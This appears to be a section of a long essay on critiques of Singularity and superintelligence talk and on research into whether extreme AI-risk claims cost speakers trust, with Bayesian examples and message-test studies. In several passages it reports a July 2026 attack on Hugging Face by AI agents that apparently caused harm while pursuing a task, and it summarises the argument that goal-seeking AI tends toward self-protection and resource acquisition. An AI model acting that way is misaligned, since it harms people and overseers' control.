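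Jimf's argument is better than simply comparing the movement to a religion, because it concerns whom to trust. If a group accepts absurd claims from its members, outsiders have good reason to give its forecasts less weight. That doesn't show the forecasts are wrong, and the argument was stronger in 2007, when few people outside the movement had examined them. Many computer scientists, economists and government officials have since done so. They disagree widely, but readers can now take the subject seriously without having to trust believers.

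### Promises in place of politics

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who spent years criticising transhumanists online, wrote the post. He used the word "superlative" for their promises of superintelligence (minds that could solve every problem), superlongevity (lives of thousands of years) and superabundance (limitless plenty).

Carrico thought that believing in these promises doesn't tell anyone what to do next, so they are not really goals. A doctor trying to cure a disease gets no help from hearing that medicine will one day abolish ageing. He argued that if transhumanists just want better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everyone already agrees with them and they don't need a movement. If they want something else, they can't claim the credibility of ordinary science for it. He concluded that the promises mainly let believers recognise one another.

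Carrico was an atheist who didn't object to religion as such, but he did object when people presented a faith as science, and still more when they used it to avoid politics. People want things that can't all happen, and they need politics to settle which will. A promise of limitless plenty implies that they won't have to settle anything. He also distrusted talk of "The Future" as a single destination that a few people could already see, since what happens will depend on what many people choose.

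Utilitarian disputed Carrico's claim that talk of ending ageing stirred up opposition and made people think of quack remedies. He considered this an open question that evidence could answer. He argued that campaigners on cancer and HIV had changed the priorities of researchers and regulators, and that a bold demand might make a modest one look reasonable, though he said he wasn't very confident in this view.

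Parts of Carrico's case no longer hold. He wrote that no serious scientist or policymaker shared these preoccupations and that they had no practical effect beyond the group. Large companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, and members of Congress have proposed a law to stop them. That bill also weakens his claim that such beliefs draw people away from politics, since people who expect a dangerous machine have a reason to lobby legislators.

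His complaint about abundance is as strong as ever. Altman hopes that a richer world can afford new policies, but that leaves open who will choose them and who will lose from them. However capable the machines become, people will still disagree about who should own them and what the owners owe everyone else.

### Warnings that advertise the product

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, blamed critics as well as enthusiasts for hype. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomed the growing number of books and articles about the problems of technology, but complained about what he called "criti-hype", in which a critic accepts a seller's account of what a product can do and then presents it as a danger. Suppose a company tells advertisers that its software can control what people buy, and a critic warns that the software controls people's minds. If the software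 barely works, both have misled the public, and the critic has given the company free publicity.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe, suggesting that people say a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a related complaint Vinsel made later, that many academics publicly condemn the harm technology does but study the latest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet, instead of the things that are hurting people now.

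The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended this criticism to the whole industry in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term that makes very different kinds of software sound like one thinking thing. In their view, a language model strings together plausible text without understanding it. They group people who promise paradise with people who predict extinction, because both describe the technology as immensely powerful. Such descriptions draw attention away from workers who lose their jobs to a worse automated service and from people whom a faulty program wrongly accuses of fraud. Bender and Hanna recommend ridicule as one response, and they think it sensible to encourage the dismissal that advocates of the Singularity dread.

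Criti-hype depends on the seller's claims being false or exaggerated, so warning about a danger that a product really poses is not criti-hype. In 2021 a reader could reasonably suspect that most talk of autonomous AI was advertising, but that suspicion was much harder to justify after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether a language model understands its text is still an open question, but a model can write a working program without understanding it in any deep sense.

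The hype argument also doesn't fit everyone who warns of catastrophe. A warning helps a company if listeners conclude that its product is impressive and that only the company can be trusted with it. It helps much less if they conclude that the government should shut the company down, as MIRI wants. But Bender and Hanna's point about attention doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. If a newspaper has room for one story about AI, an article about extinction leaves no room for one about the person wrongly accused of fraud.

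Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, combined the religious and commercial criticisms and added the influence of science fiction. He accused leading AI companies of using talk of danger to argue that only they should be licensed to build the most advanced systems. He also borrowed a test in which a reader replaces the word "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity". In many stories about superintelligence, the meaning doesn't change. A speaker could try the same substitution for "AI" in a draft. A promise that AI will "solve" the economy fails the test because it would mean much the same with "magic" in place of "AI". A bill that defines advanced AI by the computing power used in training passes, since it would make no sense after the substitution.

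Grba's central objection is that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close a machine is to superintelligence, and that there is no earlier case to check the forecasts against. He concluded that such speculation can't justify policy. The gaps he identifies are a fair reason to distrust anyone who claims to know when superintelligence will arrive. But they also undermine confident forecasts that it won't, and officials still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

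He also saw no reason to believe that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would decide by itself to dominate people. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood gives the usual answer, which is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did harm while pursuing their task, with no goal of dominating people.

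### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid the quarrel about religion and offer a rival forecast. They write that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but that people should not treat it as a separate species with a will of its own. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

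Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the difference between inventing something and using it. Researchers first develop a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly change how they work. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stressed the large gap between a model and a useful product. A high test score, for example, doesn't show that a hospital can safely rely on the model. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control of it with measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

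*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of their claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could rely on control without also giving the systems acceptable aims. It came from the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives within a few years. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepted that the effects might be gradual at first but argued that a gradual start doesn't make a technology similar to earlier ones.

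Their advice about planning also has a weakness. In a passage quoted by a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they say they see no need to picture a more distant world, because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. If superintelligence does arrive, they argue, people will be better placed by then to prepare for what follows. This is sensible if change is slow, but it fails in the case their opponents worry about, where change is fast and people may have no time to prepare.

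Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide to *AI as Normal Technology* in September 2025, explaining that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how soon it could arrive and how quickly its effects would follow, and readers can discuss those questions without treating either side as a cult.

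Rapid gains on AI tests since then don't refute them, because they had expected capabilities to run ahead of practical use. The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for their view, because they had relied on fairly ordinary safeguards and a leading company's safeguards failed. They could reply that the company should have had better safeguards, and one incident can't show whether those would have been enough.

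### The Singularity Shadow

Wood accepts much of what the critics say about enthusiasts. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, he lists seven habits that surround the idea and put people off it:

- *Timescale determinism* is confidence in a particular date, such as 2045. Wood compares it to the Bible scholars who calculated that the rapture would come in 1843.
- *Outcome determinism* is certainty that the result will be wonderful, or that it will be terrible.
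- *Hyping* is exaggerated praise for a particular method, company or person.
- *Risk complacency* is playing down the dangers, often because people hope the Singularity will come in time to save them from ageing.
- *Term overloading* is using "Singularity" for several different ideas.
- *Anti-regulation fundamentalism* is the belief that governments should never slow the technology down.
- *Preoccupation* is neglect of nearer problems, such as climate change, because superintelligence will supposedly solve them.

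Enthusiasts with these habits make claims that are too hopeful, too exact or too vague, and critics conclude that the whole subject has the same faults. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood calls this "a bad error of reasoning", because the arguments for taking the Singularity seriously don't depend on those habits. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* similarly argues that a hostile reader can find somebody despicable in almost any movement and then blame everyone else in it.

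He is right about the logic, since Good's argument is no weaker if Kurzweil's date is wrong. But most listeners can't check the arguments and must judge them partly by who makes them. If nearly everyone they hear from has several of these habits, they would be unwise to take the forecasts on trust. It is also unclear how much remains once a speaker gives up all seven. Wood's core claim is that machines much more intelligent than people may emerge, with consequences that are hard to foresee. Listeners will find that easier to accept than Kurzweil's version, partly because it promises much less.

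Wood also suggests that some critics resist the idea of the Singularity because they are afraid to think about death or human extinction, or because they want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match. Critics make a similar argument about believers, who they say want to escape death. Both explanations may be right about some people, but neither shows what machines will be able to do.

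On dw2, Wood gave "three cheers" to the criticism of technology billionaires in Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, but thought the book went badly wrong about superintelligence. By Wood's account, Becker assumes that engineers would have to understand and copy the brain before they could build superintelligence, and that the danger depends on smooth exponential growth. Modern AI has already made the first assumption look out of date. Wood also complains that Becker treats Elon Musk's naive plans for Mars as a reason to ignore Musk's worries about AI.

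Chace writes in *Taking Back Control of the Singularity* that merely mentioning the Singularity angers some people, and that Wood wants to calm them. Wood has sometimes tried to do this by changing his vocabulary. When he introduced a political project called RAFT 2035, he told supporters that the word "transhumanist" had become less prominent because it provoked hostile reactions. Critics who think better wording only hides the idea could quote this against him, though he was open about his reason and gave it on a public website.

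### Doubt as a political tool

Scepticism can serve somebody's interests too. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies had done something similar. They only had to persuade people that scientists were still arguing about whether smoking was safe, not prove that it was.

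Baum thought this would work even better for AI, because the subject really is uncertain and a company could find plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. He did not accuse those sceptics of bad faith, and in 2018 he considered most of the debate honest.

His warning has only partly come true. Unlike tobacco executives, several heads of AI companies have since talked publicly about the danger of their own products, which is why the theory of criti-hype appeals to so many people. But the same company can tell investors that its machines will soon outthink everyone and tell legislators that talk of losing control is science fiction.

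Baum's warning that companies may sponsor doubt can also be misused. An enthusiast can use it to dismiss an honest critic as a tool of industry, just as a reader of Vinsel can dismiss an honest warning as an advertisement. A company that wants fewer rules could quote Narayanan and Kapoor, and one that wants investors could quote Yudkowsky on how powerful the machines will be. A listener would still have to look at the arguments to find out who is right.

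## Do extreme claims make people dismiss the whole subject?

People who judge an argument about superintelligence by who makes it may take a strange claim as a sign that the speaker is unreliable. In 2010 multifoliaterose thought strange claims were turning people against the whole subject of existential risk, but he based this on the reactions of people he knew. Researchers have since tested alarming messages about AI and climate change on thousands of people. Their results suggest that people often reject an extreme claim but still take the rest of the subject seriously. It is much less clear whether they still trust the person who made the claim.

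### How a strange claim costs trust

Bayes's rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it shows how an odd claim can damage a speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a speaker is reliable, meaning competent and honest. The speaker then says that people will soon copy their minds into computers. The listener thinks a reliable speaker would say this with a probability of 0.1, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.6. The chance that the speaker is reliable is now:

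(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28 per cent

Out of 100 speakers like this one, the listener expects 70 to be reliable, and 7 of those 70 to make the claim. Of the 30 unreliable speakers, 18 would make it. So only 7 of the 25 speakers who make the claim would be reliable.

Now suppose the same claim has become ordinary, and a reliable speaker has a 0.5 probability of making it. Then 35 reliable speakers make it, along with the same 18 unreliable ones, and trust falls only to 66 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the penalty always depends on how much more likely an unreliable speaker is than a reliable one to make the claim. That depends largely on how plausible the public already finds it.

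The loss of trust spreads to the speaker's other claims. Suppose the listener expects reliable people to be right 90 per cent of the time about everyday matters, such as which jobs AI is affecting, and unreliable people to be right half the time. The remark about uploading might then lower the chance the listener gives to the speaker's statement about jobs from 78 per cent to 61 per cent. The listener still thinks the statement is probably true, and somebody who has read about AI and jobs elsewhere doesn't have to rely on this speaker. The subject loses the most credibility when the speaker is the listener's only source.

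Wildeford's budget of weirdness points describes a similar loss, and Bayes's rule shows why his critic was right that the budget isn't fixed. If the listener judged a second, equally strange claim separately, trust would fall from 28 per cent to about 6. Trust would fall much less if the second claim obviously followed from the first, because anybody who believed the first would probably make the second too. Transhumanists might even trust the speaker more, since they would expect well-informed people to be more likely than ignorant ones to predict uploading.

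Surveys suggest which claims the public already finds ordinary. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a survey of Americans, 63 per cent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, presumably because they thought it could be built, and the median forecast put artificial general intelligence only two years away. Swedes seem to find the idea less plausible. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 82.6 per cent of the 1,026 respondents expected AI to produce medical breakthroughs, but only 28.4 per cent expected artificial general intelligence. A speaker in Sweden could therefore promise new medicines and lose almost no trust, but would lose more by predicting a machine as capable as a person. Only a quarter of the people invited took the Swedish survey, and they may have known or cared more about AI than other Swedes.

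### Fear, and the company of extremists

People might also reject an extreme claim because it upsets them. Many people believe the world is basically fair and stable, and that those who do no wrong will mostly be all right. News that millions of innocent people will suffer threatens this *belief in a just world*, and some people deny the news to protect the belief. On this account, it doesn't matter much who the speaker is or how odd the claim sounds.

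The two explanations predict different reactions to pleasant claims. Someone protecting their belief in a just world has a reason to deny that AI will kill everyone, but not that it will let everyone live to 500. A listener who judges the speaker by how plausible the claims sound may reject both.

A third possibility is that an extreme speaker helps the cause by making moderates look reasonable, which sociologists call the *radical flank effect*. In the 1980s Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States had received more money from outside donors as militant groups became more active. Utilitarian similarly suggested that a bold demand to end ageing might help a modest one. If the effect applies to AI, campaigners who want a worldwide halt make mandatory safety tests look mild, even if the public thinks the campaigners are cranks.

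In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a movement's radical faction increases support for its moderate one. Participants who read about such a movement supported the moderates more only when the radical faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect. People who talk about the Singularity mostly make radical predictions but spread them by ordinary means, such as books and podcasts, so the finding gives little reason to hope that wild predictions will make sober ones more acceptable.

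### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

The largest experiments on AI come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

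Each participant saw either five news headlines with a short opening text or no headlines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and another only about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

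The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

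Hoes and Gilardi were studying distraction, but their results are also evidence about dismissal. A reader who decided that the whole subject was nonsense would have lowered their ratings of everyday harms too. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised those ratings by 0.18 on the five-point scale. The rise was smaller in the third experiment and could have been chance. The only hint of dismissal came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of everyday harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. When the researchers asked the question again in the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.11 higher, a difference too small to mean anything.

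Throughout, people thought everyday harms were more likely than existential ones. They could apparently consider extinction unlikely without dismissing the other worries.

These are averages, so a few people could have given up on the subject while others grew more concerned. The headlines also looked like they came from a respectable newspaper, and a person who would accept an alarming claim from that source might not accept it from a stranger with a blog. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, adds that extinction talk might still influence funders and regulators even if it doesn't distract individual readers.

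Professional critics also often dismiss a claim without dismissing its subject. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* article that quoted critics who thought extinction claims sounded more like religion than research. These critics plainly dismissed the claims, and their opinions matter to scientists and officials. But *Nature*'s editors wanted more attention on AI's present risks and objected only to the talk of doomsday.

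### The message that comes last

Campaigners often cite message tests as evidence that the public won't listen to talk of extinction. The clearest example is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a test that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran for the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to involve the public in AI policy. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

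Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by arguing that people defend themselves against reminders of death. They thought most people would probably dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They may be right, but the test can't show this. People had to choose the least compelling of four messages, so they could pick one they still found convincing. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing, and cared most about their children, would have produced much the same ranking as someone who found extinction absurd. The test suggests that a campaigner with room for only one sentence should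 probably talk about jobs, but it doesn't show that adding a second sentence about extinction would do any harm.

In 2023, another survey, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked Americans whether they agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more, especially climate change. People who gave this reason may still believe AI is dangerous.

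### Forecasts that come too soon

A claim can sound extreme partly because of its date. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from nursing to software engineering. The forecast arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

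In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with early dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract. Menon and Zhang had expected the early dates to alarm people into wanting action. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment than the control group, but did not change their views on policy.

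ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read the 2060 forecast worried more about losing jobs within the next ten years than people who read the 2026 forecast. Menon and Zhang suspected that many people didn't believe a date two years away. This explanation fits Bayes's rule, because a forecast that sounds wrong makes the forecaster look unreliable and so carries less weight than a milder one. But they didn't test how credible people found the forecasters. The university's own summary, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, which seems to point the other way. It is safer to conclude that moving the date closer had little effect either way.

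Even on the least favourable reading, people didn't dismiss the subject. Those who read that AI would transform work within two years were no less willing to support retraining or a basic income than those who had read nothing. They were no more willing either, which will disappoint campaigners who hoped a frightening date would increase support.

### People who hear the whole argument

A headline leaves out the reasons for a claim, so the result might be different for people who hear the whole case. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from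 89 people surveyed both before and after the event.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

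If blunt talk of extinction put newcomers off, some of those 15 should have lowered their estimates. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they already put the chance of disaster at about even, far higher than most AI researchers do. The claim was nearly ordinary to them, so on the Bayesian account Soares risked little of their trust by making it. There was also no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

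The second survey may also have missed people who dismissed Soares. About 180 people came, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. Some probably left for unrelated reasons, but anyone who decided halfway through that he was a crank, and left, would be in this group too.

Reading alone has given mixed results. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor at reporting how much their views have changed, and they can usually tell what answer a researcher hopes for.

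The survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better design, in which participants were randomly assigned one of four passages to read. One was by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, and another was Bill Joy's warning about several dangerous technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly described superintelligence in the near future, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. The experts' beliefs did not change significantly, though the whole survey had only 111 experts, so each group was small enough that only a large change would have shown up. Still, the vivid scenario evidently didn't convert the experts or drive many of them away.

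### When the claim became news

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gave researchers an unplanned chance to see what happens when a strange claim starts to seem ordinary. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, was running focus groups on AI risk that summer with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened to a script.

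In the late July sessions, participants heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the August sessions, the full story of an attack involving AI agents had come out, so the researchers replaced the three names with a simple account of what the agents had done. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Predictions that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

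The story made people easier to persuade, as one would expect if they had doubted the claim in July because it sounded made up. This fits the Bayesian account better than the just-world account. The story also made the future sound more frightening, so people protecting a belief in a fair world should have resisted harder.

The same sessions included a script by imaginary optimists that promised rapidly improving health and longevity, more food and a stronger economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises, and they rejected the idea that AI would be an infinitely patient tutor for children. Good news does not threaten a belief in a just world, so this disbelief is hard to explain except as doubt about the claims or the people making them.

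Participants in July also supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Many conservatives rejected the most extreme part of the message but still supported the policies it was meant to promote. The script had begun with problems they already recognised, such as lost jobs and harm to children, which gave them reasons to want the policies even if they didn't believe the prediction of catastrophe.

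This evidence has limits. Engagious published no scores, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Engagious was also looking for arguments in favour of safety rules, so it had less reason to write a good script for the optimists. The August script differed in other ways too. For example, it included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. Participants responded by naming films and television programmes, including *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Speakers usually dread that comparison, but these participants made it while becoming more worried.

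### Dire warnings about the climate

The idea that frightening messages backfire comes in large part from two small experiments on climate change, which Feinberg and Willer published in 2011 as *Apocalypse Soon?*. They first measured how strongly 97 undergraduates believed in a just world and how sceptical they were about global warming. The students then read a news article on the subject. Half the articles ended with warnings of apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut carbon emissions (Association for Psychological Science, *global warming warnings can backfire*). Students who read the hopeful ending became more open to believing in global warming. Those who read the apocalyptic one became more sceptical if they believed strongly in a just world.

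For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online and asked them to unscramble sentences. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* quotes two of the sentences. Half the participants got ones like "Somehow justice will always prevail", to temporarily strengthen their belief that the world is just, and the others got ones like "Often, justice will not prevail". After a frightening message about global warming, the first group were more sceptical than the second and less willing to change how they lived.

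With 45 people in two groups, a few unusual participants could have produced this result. Feinberg and Willer later joined a replication study. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) described the original experiments as underpowered and said that public opinion on the climate had also shifted since. Speakers shouldn't rely on the 2011 experiments as proof that alarming messages backfire.

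Willer and colleagues also describe the original result more exactly than most people who cite it. Among believers in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did. If the same holds for AI, the effect of a warning depends largely on whether it comes with a solution. MIRI proposes an international halt, but a listener who thinks governments would never agree to one has in effect heard a warning with no solution.

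*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study, tested a frightening message against ten other approaches. Experts proposed all 11 approaches, and researchers in 63 countries gathered answers from about 59,500 people between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. The frightening message gave people a series of grim facts about the effects of climate change, in the doom-laden style of much news coverage. Another approach tried to make the problem feel close to home, and another had people write a letter to a member of a future generation.

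The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees. Most effects were small and appeared mainly among people who weren't already sceptics. Making the problem feel close raised belief by 2.3 per cent, more than any other approach. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent, and the grim facts raised willingness to share the most, by 12.1 per cent. No approach got people to do more of the tedious task, and several, including the grim facts, made them do less.

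People who had just dismissed climate change as a scare story would hardly have become more willing to spread information about it. The grim message seems to have made people want to talk about the problem more than do anything that took effort. A speaker who judges success by how widely a talk circulates could easily mistake interest in discussing the problem for willingness to act on it.

Climate scientists also have an advantage over forecasters of the Singularity. By 2022 most people had heard for decades that the climate was changing, and knew that the great majority of scientists agreed. On the Bayesian account, a frightening statement about the climate therefore did little harm to the speaker's credibility. A statement that people will live inside computers could do much more harm, so these results probably make extreme claims about AI look safer than they are.

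### What the experiments leave out

Between them, these researchers asked people what they believed, how worried they were, which messages they found compelling, which policies they supported and what they would share. None measured how much people trusted a speaker before and after that speaker made an extreme claim. So the loss of trust that worried multifoliaterose, and that Bayes's rule describes, is still mostly theoretical. The closest evidence is indirect, such as people seeming to discount a forecast for 2026.

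Experiments also miss the most common kind of dismissal, which is to stop paying attention, because online participants are paid to read to the end. Outside an experiment, a person who finds a headline ridiculous doesn't click on it. They may also tell a friend that the whole subject is silly, and the data won't include that friend.

These studies also didn't test the kind of speculation about life after the Singularity that most worries advocates. The optimists' script at Engagious came closest, but it combined longevity with food and the economy, and it promised better health rather than immortality. The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues did study uploading, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018). Participants read about a scientist who moves his mind into a computer. Those who knew a lot of science fiction approved of it more, while those who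 were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. These results suggest who might object to uploading, but they don't show whether predicting that everyone will be able to upload makes a speaker harder to believe, because participants judged only what the scientist did.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write a short talk on AI and medicine, and add to half the copies a paragraph in which the speaker predicts that people will upload their minds. Participants would then rate how much they trusted the speaker, how much they believed the medical claims, and how seriously they took AI in general. Comparing the two groups' ratings would show whether the extra paragraph had damaged the credibility of the speaker, the medical claims or the whole subject. If researchers also asked participants beforehand how plausible they found uploading, they could check whether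 the penalty shrinks as the idea becomes more familiar.

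## How missed forecasts and commercial interest affect belief in the speaker

People who have no idea whether mind uploading will ever happen can still ask whether a speaker's earlier predictions came true, and whether the speaker profits if listeners believe the new ones. These are sensible questions, but people often answer them badly. They count a missed forecast as a failure even when the forecaster never claimed to be sure, and they assume they know which claims would benefit a company.

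### Dates that have passed

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the 20th century, but nobody did. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993 and predicted in his own abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had already pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave firmer dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone who quotes only the abstract can therefore say that the forecast expired in 2023, although the range in the full paper runs to the end of 2030.

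Yudkowsky set 2010 as the deadline for building a seed AI, though he preferred 2005. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" and allowed that progress in both AI and nanotechnology might be slower. Misread as a forecast, the deadline looks like an even clearer failure. His reason for the deadline did fail, since nobody has come close to building the nanotechnological weapons he feared. This harms his credibility more than the misreading does, because he had used that danger to justify hurrying and leaving the public out.

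In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, which he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 127 of them (86 per cent) entirely or essentially correct and only three wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and they gave much lower marks. When he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

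Some of the gap comes from vague wording, which Kurzweil could interpret generously when he judged his own forecasts. A forecaster who wants credit for a good record should let someone else score the forecasts and agree beforehand on what would count as a miss.

### What one miss should cost

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2027, and another gives 5 per cent. The date passes and it hasn't happened. The first forecaster had given this result a 70 per cent chance and the second 95 per cent, so the odds that the first understands the subject better change by a factor of:

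0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74

The miss is weak evidence against the forecaster who said 30 per cent. A listener who had thought the two forecasters equally good should now give that one a 42 per cent chance of being the better forecaster, down from 50. If AI had taken over the research, the evidence in that forecaster's favour would have been strong, because the odds would have risen by a factor of six (0.30 / 0.05) and the chance to 86 per cent.

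Most people never hear the 30 per cent figure. They see a headline that an expert expects AI to take over research by 2027, and they reasonably assume the expert is fairly sure. If the expert had been 95 per cent sure, the factor after a miss would be 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, and the listener's estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 5. The forecaster therefore loses credibility over a claim that an editor made.

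Forecasters can't use this excuse for ever. Ten separate misses at 30 per cent reduce the odds about as much as one miss at 95 per cent. But if all ten forecasts depended on the same assumption about computer chips, the misses should count for little more than one.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence. To prevent misunderstandings, they later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their *mode*, the single most likely year, and that their *medians*, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that launched the scenario, already had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far more people saw the scenario's title.

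The most likely year in a forecast can be very different from the median. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the other 45 per cent left for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event will not happen then. The median is the middle of 2029.

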